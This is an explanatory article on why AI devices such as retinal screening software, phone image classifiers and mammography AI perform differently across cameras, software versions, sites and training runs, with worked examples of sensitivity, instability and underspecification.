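# Differences in how AI devices are built and configured, and the risk of malfunction in new settings

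## What an AI device consists of and where makers' choices differ

An AI device is a product or service whose output depends on a trained model, a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted using example data. The term also covers the sensor that supplies the model's input, the processor that runs it, the ordinary software that carries data in and results out, and the settings. Examples include scanners that mark suspected tumours, phones that unlock by face recognition, driver-assistance systems and chatbots on remote servers.

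Two devices sold for the same job can give different answers about the same person, and a single device can do well in one hospital and badly in the next. Training accounts for part of this, configuration for more of it, and the environment for the rest. Configuration here means everything that people can set differently without retraining the model, such as the number format, the software versions or the score that triggers an alert. The environment is the equipment, people, tasks and physical conditions around the device. A site is one place of use, such as a hospital, a city or a data centre.

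### From the camera to the referral

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can blind people who notice no symptoms until late. Screening means photographing the retina and sending people with signs of disease to an eye specialist. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis of this kind without a clinician reading the image. The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

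An examination starts with photographs of the eyes. A member of the office staff took two of each eye with a Topcon NW400, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Makers differ in which cameras their devices work with. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits IDx-DR to the NW400. According to the clearance from the FDA (2023), EyeArt, made by the Californian company Eyenuk, works with the NW400 and two Canon models if the images have at least 1.69 megapixels. The FDA record for a third product, AEYE-DS, lists the NW400 and the Optomed Aurora. iPredict-DR, which the FDA (2026) cleared in July 2026, uses the iCare DRSplus, as Fierce Biotech reported.

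Software checks the photographs before any diagnosis. IDx-DR has separate detectors for the area of retina in view, focus, colour balance and exposure. If the images fail, the operator can retake them up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make three more attempts. Makers choose how poor a photograph their device will accept. A strict check leaves more patients without a result, while a lenient one bases more diagnoses on blurred images. Eyenuk revised its checking module between versions 2.1.0 and 2.2.0 of EyeArt, so the strictness of the check can change between versions of the same product.

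The photographs that pass go to the model. In IDx-DR this is a set of detectors for the known signs of the disease: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. IDx trained most of them as convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image recognition, on more than a million small patches of retinal images. A separately trained algorithm merges their outputs. Another maker could train one network on whole photographs, each labelled only as ill or healthy, and the network would learn from the training data which features to use. Abràmoff and colleagues expect the lesion-by-lesion design to be less affected by small changes in the image and less prone to ethnic bias. Their trial found no significant effect of race, ethnicity or site on accuracy. But it had only 198 ill patients across ten sites, about twenty each, and could have missed a moderate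 difference between sites.

Running a model takes a very large number of multiplications and additions, and the maker decides where to do them. EyeArt sends the images over the internet to computers in a data centre. *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care* (Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Verily camera that has some intelligent features on board and sends its images to cloud software for grading. A maker could also put the whole model on a small chip in the camera, perhaps with a shorter number format to save memory. Moving a model to such a chip can introduce errors, according to *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022). Many AI frameworks use Python, whereas the control program of a small embedded chip is usually in C or C++, and differences in memory management are another cause of errors.

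A threshold then converts the model's output into a positive or negative result. IDx fixed the threshold before the trial. Another maker could let each clinic adjust it, either to miss fewer patients but raise more false alarms, or the reverse.

The device also includes conventional software that moves the files, enforces the order of steps and prints the report. IDx-DR returns one result for the patient, while EyeArt returns separate results for each eye and for two grades of disease. Makers can also choose how many photographs to require. Innolitics (2022), which summarises FDA records, gives figures for AEYE-DS from a study of 531 people. With two images per eye, the device flagged 94.7% of ill patients and left 88.6% of the others unflagged; with one image, the figures were 93.0% and 91.4%. The two sensitivities fit 54 and 53 patients out of 57, so the apparent loss from dropping an image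 may reflect a single patient.

The last component is the operator, a nurse or assistant. Operators in the IDx-DR trial had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. About 65% of patients completed the four photographs at the first attempt, and 24% needed the eye drops. Makers also decide, within limits, how much training to require. The US rule for retinal diagnostic software (eCFR, *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, as of August 2026) requires them to provide a training programme, test its effect on users, describe how the camera hardware affects performance, and measure how far results vary with the user and the camera. The operator's action on the result matters as much as the photograph. A result of "detected" leads to a referral, and "not detected" leads to another test in a year.

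### Sensitivity and specificity

The sensitivity of a device of this sort is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease and left 556 of the 621 others unflagged. After statistical adjustments that the investigators had fixed in advance, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

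Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 200 have the disease, and the device performs exactly as in the trial.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 174 | 74 | 248 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 726 | 752 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If seven in ten of a device's referrals are correct at one clinic, that share can fall when the device is moved to another where only 50 in 1,000 patients are ill. There it flags 44 of the 50, misses 6, and also flags 88 healthy patients, so only one referral in three is correct. Staff may well conclude that the device is faulty, although it still misses the same share of ill patients and flags the same share of healthy ones. The share of correct referrals is therefore a poor basis for comparing sites.

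Sensitivity and specificity vary less, but they still depend on which patients a clinic sees. IDx-DR detected 37 of 38 patients whose disease was severe enough to threaten sight. A clinic whose patients arrive with advanced disease would therefore measure a higher sensitivity than one that sees mostly early cases.

### Malfunctions that raise no alarm

US law defines a malfunction as "the failure of a device to meet its performance specifications" or otherwise to perform as intended. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), those specifications include every claim in the labelling. The same idea applies to devices outside medicine. A device malfunctions when it performs worse than its maker states for the intended use, which includes producing wrong outputs without an error message.

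Under this definition, a single missed patient does not show that a device is malfunctioning. A stated sensitivity of 87% implies that the device will miss 13 of every 100 people who are ill. If it misses 30 of every 100 at some clinic, it is malfunctioning there, but each miss looks the same as the misses expected at the stated sensitivity. The maker's claims also cover only the intended use, so they do not apply when a clinic connects a camera that is not listed on the label.

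The trial shows that some failures are visible to staff and others are not. After all attempts, 33 patients received the message "insufficient quality". Ten of them had the disease, but staff knew that none of the 33 had a diagnosis. The device gave an ordinary negative result to 25 other patients who had the disease and to 556 healthy people, and nothing on the screen distinguished the two groups.

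Part of the reason is that a model computes a number for any image of the right format, however unlike its training images, and the program does not crash. According to Steimers and Schneider, the model's own certainty can serve as a warning where training data are plentiful. It can be measured, for instance, by how far a case lies from the boundary between "ill" and "healthy". Where data are sparse, there is little evidence of where the boundary should lie, so a large distance from it does not show that the result is reliable. Clinics most need the warning for cases such as those from an unfamiliar camera or an unusual patient, but these can fall where data are sparse and the warning is least reliable.

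The other reason is that at most sites nobody knows the right answer for each patient. Abràmoff and colleagues got these answers by sending certified photographers to every office and having three experts grade each set of images. Even so, with 198 ill patients, they could only estimate that the true sensitivity was between 81.8% and 91.2%. A clinic that sees two ill patients a week would need almost two years of expert grading to reach the same precision.

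### What risk taxonomies call the problem

Researchers and public bodies have drawn up many catalogues of what can go wrong with AI. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, put the number at 74 or more. Steimers and Schneider's catalogue, written for the German institute for occupational safety, suits this subject because it starts from machines and accidents. It lists eight sources of risk. Three are ethical: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five affect whether a system keeps working: the complexity of the task and usage environment, transparency and explainability, security, system hardware, and technological maturity.

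Steimers and Schneider's usage environment category covers devices used in conditions their designers did not foresee. For example, a replacement sensor may run at a different bias voltage (a constant electrical offset) and so shift all the data that reach the model, or software that finds people in social-network photographs may fail to recognise workers in protective clothing. Their system hardware category includes stray radiation that flips a bit in memory, timing errors between parallel processors, and the difficulty of transferring a trained model to a small chip. They added hardware only after they checked their draft against investigations of fatal accidents and found that hardware weaknesses had contributed to some of them.

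They also distinguish reliability from robustness, terms that people often use interchangeably. A reliable system maintains its performance under specified conditions for a specified time, while a robust system does so under any circumstances of its use. Whether IDx-DR maintains its performance on an NW400 camera in a primary care office is a question of reliability, and whether it does so on an unlisted camera is a question of robustness.

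The scheme has no single heading for differences between devices. It puts a new sensor under environment and a new processor under hardware, though a hospital would consider both new equipment. It also does not give the size of any effect. Galdon Clavell and colleagues likewise argue that almost all such catalogues list risks without turning them into tests with measured results. Their own taxonomy includes reliability as one of ten categories, but the case they work through in full concerns leaks of personal data.

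### Three comparisons

To measure a camera's effect, a tester keeps the model and the patients the same and changes only the camera, as Eyenuk did with EyeArt 2.2.0. According to the FDA record, the device flagged 70 of 73 diseased eyes (95.9%) with the Canon cameras and 68 of 72 (94.4%) with the Topcon. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* reports a larger difference in specificity, which was 86.4% with Canon and 91.1% with Topcon. That gap amounts to about a dozen of the study's roughly 250 healthy eyes, many from the same patients, so it is weak evidence of a real camera effect. The design is still right for measuring the equipment's effect, though it cannot show how the model compares with a competitor's.

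Comparing products on one task requires testing them on the same patients against the same correct answers. Such a test can show which product misses fewer people and whether the products miss the same ones, which figures from separate studies cannot. The review *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives a sensitivity of 87.2% for IDx-DR and 96% for EyeArt, but these figures don't establish that EyeArt is better, because the two devices examined different people. Ranking products by sensitivity across studies would also put the portable camera in *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* first, because its software caught every patient who needed referral. However, only 17 patients needed referral, and the software's specificity was 57.8%.

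The remaining comparison is of one product in different places. It comes closest to what users experience, and a hospital needs it to judge whether a device will work on its own premises. It is also the hardest to interpret, because patients, staff, equipment and grading may all change together. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues offer three likely causes. The experts in the trial worked from stereoscopic photographs that covered more than twice the area available to the device. Professional photographers took the experts' pictures, while newly trained staff took the device's. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, which left less room for favourable selection. It is not possible to tell from the trial how much each cause contributed to the difference.

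The choice of grading criteria alone can affect a device's measured sensitivity more than all other differences. In the Netherlands, researchers ran IDx-DR 2.0 on images from the Hoorn Diabetes Care System and had three retinal specialists grade the same images by two sets of criteria. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the device's sensitivity was 91% under criteria from a European diabetes study and 68% under the international clinical scale. The American trial found a sensitivity of 87.2%, so the Dutch result looks slightly better under the European criteria and far worse under the international scale.

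## Cameras, scanners and image processing

Two cameras pointed at the same object give a model different pixel values, because each has its own lens, sensor and processing software. Eyenuk's comparison of Canon and Topcon cameras was too small to measure this effect well. Larger experiments with phones and X-ray machines give better estimates, and some show which step between the sensor and the model causes it.

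### From light to numbers

A camera sensor is a grid of cells that turn light into electric charge. The charge does not show the light's colour, so the maker puts a red, green or blue filter over each cell, and each cell records a single colour. Software estimates the two missing colours from the neighbouring cells, a step known as demosaicing. Different methods give different results mostly at edges and in fine patterns, where neighbouring cells receive different light. Colour correction then rescales the colours so that white looks white under both daylight and a lamp. Noise reduction smooths out random variation between pixels but also removes some real texture. In a phone, a specialised chip called the image signal processor does most of this processing.

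The phone then compresses the picture. JPEG compression divides it into small blocks, represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A quality setting controls how much it rounds. PNG stores every pixel exactly. Before a model can use a compressed file, other software has to decode it into pixels, and two decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same file.

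### One model on five phones

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured how these differences affect a model's answers. They mounted a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and phones from LG, HTC and Motorola in front of a computer screen, in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones photographed each one from five angles. The same MobileNetV2 model, a small image-recognition model designed for phones, then classified all 68,125 photographs, and the researchers checked its answers by hand.

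The model's accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures, it was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on at least one other's. Cidon and colleagues call this percentage "instability", and a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss it. The measure excludes pictures that the model got wrong on every phone, even where the wrong answers differed, because it is hard to say which of two wrong answers is worse.

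Some disagreement occurs even with the same equipment. The researchers took two photographs a moment apart with the same Galaxy S10, without touching it, and the model labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". But the labels varied much less within a single phone than between phones, so random noise explains only part of the disagreement.

On most unstable pictures the model's confidence was low, and it was about the same for right and wrong answers. These pictures lie close to the boundary between two answers, where a tiny change can change the result. For a noticeable group of other unstable pictures, confidence was very high on one phone and low on another. A developer who tested only the phone with high confidence would have no reason to suspect those pictures.

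### How equal accuracy can hide disagreement

Suppose two phones photograph the same ten objects and one model classifies all the photographs.

| Object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| Phone B | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |

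Both phones have an accuracy of 60%, but they disagree on objects 5 to 8, so instability is 40%. In general, if *a* and *b* are the two accuracies and *c* is the share of objects on which both phones are right, then

instability = *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

Here that is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. Measuring accuracy gives *a* and *b* but not *c*. With both accuracies at 60%, *c* can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, so instability can lie between 0 and 80%. Instability can never be smaller than the gap between the two accuracies.

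Adding a phone can raise instability but never lower it. For example, if a third phone got object 1 wrong, instability would be at least 50%. A result for five phones is therefore not directly comparable with a result for two.

### Which step causes the disagreement

To separate the causes, Cidon and colleagues took unprocessed photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung and varied one processing step at a time. They also loaded identical image files onto five other phones, without using the cameras.

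| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85 and 50 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Conversion of the raw image | ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Operating system and processor | five phones | – | 0.64% |

Compression did not reduce accuracy. The files at quality 50 were a twelfth the size of those at quality 100, and the model scored half a point higher on them. However, some of its answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which the accuracy figures don't show.

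The image processor was the hardest step to test because the researchers knew of no phone that gives direct access to its full processing chain. They used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, as stand-ins. The figure of 14.11% shows how far two complete conversions of the same raw data can differ, and two real phones might differ more or less. Part of it also reflects a difference in quality between the two conversions. By the formula above, the model was right only on the ImageMagick version for about 9.5% of pictures and only on the Photoshop version for about 4.7%.

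In the test of operating systems and processors, the Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave one set of identical results, and the Samsung, Google and Sony phones gave another. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the decoded pictures and found that the Huawei and Xiaomi phones had decoded the JPEG files into different pixels from the other three. When they repeated the test with PNG files, the instability disappeared. Processors can round numbers differently, but that changed no answers in this test.

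The four figures add up to about twice the instability between the five phones, which is possible because the same borderline picture can change its label at several steps.

Cidon and colleagues conclude that image processing explains most of the instability, but another of their results makes this less certain. They saved raw images from the iPhone and the Samsung and converted both sets with the same program, which should have removed the differences in compression and much of the difference in processing. Instability fell by only 11.5% on average. They suggest that the phones had already partly processed the "raw" images. Differences between lenses and sensors, which they did not test separately, would explain the result equally well. The experiments show that processing differences are large enough to cause this much disagreement, but it is less clear how much of the disagreement between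 real phones processing caused.

### Training a model to tolerate different cameras

A developer could collect photographs from every phone on the market and train on all of them, but there are thousands of models and they change constantly. Cidon and colleagues instead adapted a method called stability training. Each training image *x* has a partner *x′*, an altered version or a photograph from another phone, and training minimises

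*L*(*x*, *x′*) = *L*₀(*x*) + α *L*ₛ(*x*, *x′*).

The first term, *L*₀, is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. The second, *L*ₛ, is a penalty for treating the two images differently, and α sets its weight. The researchers tried two versions of *L*ₛ. One is the relative entropy between the two sets of predicted probabilities,

*L*ₛ = −Σⱼ *P*(*y*ⱼ|*x*) log [*P*(*y*ⱼ|*x′*) / *P*(*y*ⱼ|*x*)],

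which is zero when the model assigns the same probabilities to both images. The other is the distance ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)‖ between the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer.

They continued training MobileNetV2 on photographs from the Samsung (fine-tuning), then measured instability between the Samsung and the iPhone.

| Partner image *x′* | Instability, embedding distance | Instability, relative entropy |
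|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| Same image with random pixel noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| Same image with altered colour, contrast, brightness and JPEG quality | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| One of ten iPhone photographs per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| iPhone photograph of the same picture | 3.91% | 6.32% |

The paper's headline reduction of 75% is apparently measured from the model before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for a good part of that, bringing the figure down to 7.22%. The best variant of stability training achieves a 46% reduction relative to that 7.22%.

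The results only weakly support the ranking of the variants. The percentages move in steps of about 0.3 points, which would fit a test set of about 330 images. If so, the best variant left 13 images unstable and ordinary fine-tuning left 24, but the gap between 3.91% and 4.52% is only two images. The matching iPhone photographs also gave the best result with one penalty and nearly the worst with the other. The result for distorted images may be the most useful to developers, because this method requires no photographs from the new phone. Besides improving consistency, stability training slightly raised accuracy.

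Another remedy changes the task rather than the model. When the correct label only had to be among the model's top three, accuracy rose and instability fell, each by about 30%. This may suit a search tool, but not a device that has to make a single decision.

### Small devices since then

The phones in this work date from the 2010s, and MobileNetV2 is small and old by current standards. The measure and the method of changing one step at a time are still useful, but 14–17% is not a reliable estimate for today's phones. Cidon and colleagues noted that phone makers were already adding processing that depends on the scene, which could make photographs from different phones less alike.

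Handheld ultrasound scanners, a newer class of small device, have a similar problem. Some include AI that guides the user's hand, recognises when the right part of the body is in view and captures the image automatically. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Huh and Park, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of such tools and related teaching materials. Several trials showed that beginners could obtain usable heart images after brief training. However, many of the studies used a single scanner at a single hospital, and few tested the software on other devices or on patients of different build. A good result in such a study applies to the software together with that scanner. This matters particularly in ultrasound because neither an expert nor an algorithm can recover information that the scan failed to capture.

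### Leaving one X-ray machine out

Orthodontists plan treatment using side-view X-rays of the head. They mark anatomical points, such as the lowest point of the chin, and calculate angles between them. Errors of up to 2 mm are commonly accepted. Özcan and Allaf (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Deep Learning Architectures for Cephalometric Landmark Detection*, tested models that place these points automatically. One of their datasets contained 1,000 images from seven X-ray machines. They trained a model on images from six machines, tested it on images from the seventh, and repeated this until each machine had been left out.

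The average error on the machine left out of training was 4.95 mm, compared with about 2.72 mm when the training set included images from all the machines. Results varied widely by machine. The model did better than usual on the Smart3D and about as well as usual on the Hyperion X5. The error rose by 66–101% on three more machines and more than doubled on the remaining two, reaching 6.55 mm on the Rotograph EVO and 7.94 mm on the ProMax with ProTouch. Özcan and Allaf trained each model three times from different random starting points, and the same machines came out best and worst each time.

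With only seven machines, the overall increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), and the authors call it indicative. Leaving out a machine also removes up to 366 of the 1,000 images from training, so part of the larger error may come from having less training data. The patients may also have differed from machine to machine. Still, a clinic cannot assume that the average applies to its own machine, because the same training method could give an error below the 2 mm limit or about four times that limit, depending on the machine.

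Özcan and Allaf also tested models on a second dataset of 400 images, all from one machine that was not among the seven used for the first. This is a form of external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a site that had no part in its development. The model with the lowest error on the first dataset, 2.47 mm, had an error of 11.13 mm on the second. Its error in locating the lowest point of the chin rose from 0.73 mm to 5.96 mm. Models trained on the single-machine dataset had errors above 20 mm on the seven-machine one. The two datasets also differ in patients, size and marking procedure, so the higher errors cannot be attributed to the machines alone.

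Training on a balanced mixture of both datasets reduced the error to about 2.1–3.5 mm on each, for all four types of model tested. This does not show that the models would work on images from another unfamiliar machine, since the training data included images from both sources.

Such tests are still fairly rare in dentistry. Ardila, Vivares-Builes and Pineda-Vélez (2026), in *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation*, searched for dental imaging studies that used data beyond the developers' own, for instance from other centres or devices. They included fifteen, which were too different to combine into an overall estimate.

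### Mammography machines and a software upgrade

Mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer, are also processed before anyone reads them. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* shows examples from four manufacturers, ranging from images with strong emphasis on sharp features (Hologic) to softer images (Siemens). Settings can also differ between machines from the same manufacturer. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) aimed to count these differences across the United Kingdom. They used images that hospitals already take for quality control, which show a standard test object that, unlike patients, is the same everywhere.

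How staff take the image also matters. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven factors, including the X-ray exposure, the compression force and the version of the machine. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, these factors affected radiologists as well as the AI models. An AI device may therefore do worse on some images because they are harder for anyone to read, so it is useful to compare how much its performance drops with how much radiologists' performance does.

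The breast screening service in Grampian, Scotland, used five Hologic machines of the same model. Researchers later ran a commercial AI product called Mia on about 56,000 of the service's past examinations. At the threshold its maker had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's scores were too high for that threshold, but they still separated women with cancer from the others well. A randomly chosen woman with cancer had about a 95% chance of scoring higher than one without.

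The researchers then set a threshold for the site, but the recall rate still jumped on four of the machines. On each, the jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. Mia itself had not changed, and a radiologist's recall rate on the same examinations showed no comparable jump. The machines were upgraded on different dates, so a sudden change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation. Separate thresholds for the two versions brought the overall rate down to 13.0%.

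### When a new threshold is not enough

A new threshold can correct scores that have all moved up or down together, but it cannot correct for greater overlap between the scores of ill and healthy people. Images from a Swiss screening programme seem to show both effects. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the product ProFound AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from Siemens, GE and Philips machines. The median score was 10 on Siemens, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips images. Among cancers that the screening programme had found, the medians were 75, 74 and 28.

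With one threshold for all three machines, the product flagged about 90% of the cancers on Siemens and GE images but only 23 of 35 (65.7%) on Philips images. A lower threshold for Philips raised this to 27 of 35 (77.1%), still below the 87.8% on Siemens images and 90.5% on GE images with their own thresholds. The radiologists found 94.3% of the cancers on the Philips images. Blum and colleagues conclude that screening programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines.

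The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it might seem. With only 35 cancers, the true sensitivity on Philips images could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The researchers also chose thresholds by giving equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, which led to an effectively stricter threshold on Philips images, where specificity was 92.0%, compared with 87.6% and 83.1% on the others. A lower threshold might have found more of the missed cancers but caused more false alarms. When the researchers averaged sensitivity and specificity, Philips scored 84.6%, only two or three points below the other machines. They also chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, which tends to inflate the results for all three machines.

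Blum and colleagues favour the explanation that the product had little training on Philips images. An executive at the manufacturer, iCAD, told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Blum and colleagues also mention positioning and the type of image file as possible causes. The product was licensed for all three machines, so a hospital could not have learned of the problem from the licence.

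### Why kidney measurements may be less sensitive

Other imaging tasks appear to tolerate differences in equipment better. In polycystic kidney disease, cysts enlarge the kidneys, and doctors use total kidney volume to judge how fast the disease will progress. A model can measure this volume by outlining the kidneys on a scan. *Are Image-Based Deep Learning Algorithms of Kidney Volume in Polycystic Kidney Disease* combined 19 studies with 9,180 scans, mostly from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The usual measure of agreement between two outlines is the Dice coefficient, which is twice their shared volume divided by the sum of their volumes and equals 1 for a perfect match. The combined value was 0.953, so if a model and an expert each outlined 1,000 ml of kidney, about 953 ml would overlap.

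The task itself probably helps, because a kidney is large and a few mistaken pixels along its edge barely change the total. Errors inside and outside the true edge also partly cancel. By contrast, a cancer on a mammogram may occupy a small part of the image, and its score has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Varied training data may help too, as it did for the head X-rays. But a high average over 19 studies is weaker evidence than a test on a scanner left out of training, because each study could have trained and tested a model on similar equipment.

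Even kidney measurements depend on the type of image. An MRI examination consists of several pulse sequences, recordings that show tissue with different contrast. Zhu, Dev and colleagues (2023) noticed that kidney volumes from a single examination could differ substantially. In *Clinical Quality Control of MRI Total Kidney Volume Measurements*, they had three experts measure the kidneys of 105 patients on five sequences, with a model's help. The combined analysis of 19 studies also found that performance varied with the MRI sequence. A hospital that changes the sequence between two visits could therefore record kidney growth that has not occurred.

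## Training choices that equal test scores do not reveal

How a model handles an unfamiliar camera also depends on chance in its training. Training starts from random numbers, so running the same program twice on the same data produces two different models. These can have the same test score but react differently to a new camera, and a buyer who knows only the score cannot tell which model is in the device.

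### Many models with the same score

Developers normally keep back part of their data before training and test the finished model on it. These held-out cases come from the same sites and equipment as the training cases. A model's held-out risk is its average penalty for errors on such cases,

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)],

where *f* is the model, *X* an input such as a photograph, *Y* the correct answer and ℓ the penalty for one case. Let *R*₀ be the lowest risk that any model of the chosen design can reach. The models that come within a small margin ε of it form the set

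*S* = {*f* : *R*(*f*) ≤ *R*₀ + ε}.

In practice ε cannot be very small, because a test on 1,000 cases measures an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models from this set. Which one it returns depends on choices that hardly affect the held-out risk. One is the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator and can determine the model's starting values and the order of the training cases.

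An epidemic forecast shows how such a choice can matter. In a standard model, β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not the two separate values. A disease with β = 1.3 and *D* = 1 grows at a rate of 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and *D* = 10. But the first disease infects about 3% of the population at once at its peak, compared with about 40% for the second. A computer that fits the model to the early counts may return either pair of values, depending on where its search starts.

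Even linear models can have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from a person's genes, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The scores did about equally well on British people, the group that had supplied the training data, but varied much more on people the researchers classed as non-British. A score's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135).

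### The same training with a different seed

For larger models, the team, mostly Google employees, trained the same model several times and changed little besides the random seed. After checking that the trained models scored nearly the same on held-out data, they ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test does not. A stress test may compare results between groups of patients within the test data, use images from another source, or alter one detail of an input and compare the outputs.

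For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that was among the best of its time, all from the same partly trained starting point. The table gives the average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
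|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet: new photographs of objects in varied positions and settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Two copies picked at random would typically differ by nearly three points on the pixelated images. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on altered ones, and a copy that did well with one kind of alteration did not reliably do well with another. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every altered set, but its copies' scores varied more when the contrast changed.

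The researchers also trained a model for diabetic retinopathy, the disease that IDx-DR detects, ten times on photographs from the United States and India. The test photographs came from five types of camera, only four of which appeared in the training data. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC varied more among the ten models on 287 images from the unfamiliar camera than on 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (one-sided *p* = 0.007).

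Two of the ten models also differed in calibration, which is how closely the risk a model predicts matches the share of patients who are actually ill. Their calibration was almost identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. If both used the same fixed threshold, they could therefore flag quite different shares of patients on the new camera. The evidence comes from a single unfamiliar camera type, so it shows that the effect occurs but not how large it usually is.

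The results for skin disease are weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to identify skin conditions from photographs and compared their accuracy on different skin tones, which dermatologists grade from I to VI. The models differed more in accuracy on some grades than they did overall. Chance could explain this for grades II, III and V but less easily for grade IV (*p* = 0.03, 798 cases). By chance alone, at least one of four such comparisons would reach that level about 11% of the time. The researchers call the finding exploratory.

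### A shortcut that works at only one site

Models in the set *S* can use different features of the image. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), shortcuts can come from scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital workflows or an uneven mix of patients.

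Suppose that half the patients at each of two hospitals are ill, and that a visible sign of the disease gives the right answer for 90% of patients at both. The developers collected their data at the first hospital, which scans most ill patients on a machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. The mark therefore also gives the right answer for 90% of patients there, but for only 50% at the second hospital. Suppose too that the sign and the mark err independently, and that a model using both picks an answer at random when they conflict.

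| The model uses | Accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital | AUC, first hospital | AUC, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The mark | 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both equally | 90% | 70% | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The test at the first hospital gives no reason to prefer the sign to the mark. If the developers choose by AUC, they will pick the model that uses both, which does worse at the second hospital than the model that uses the sign alone.

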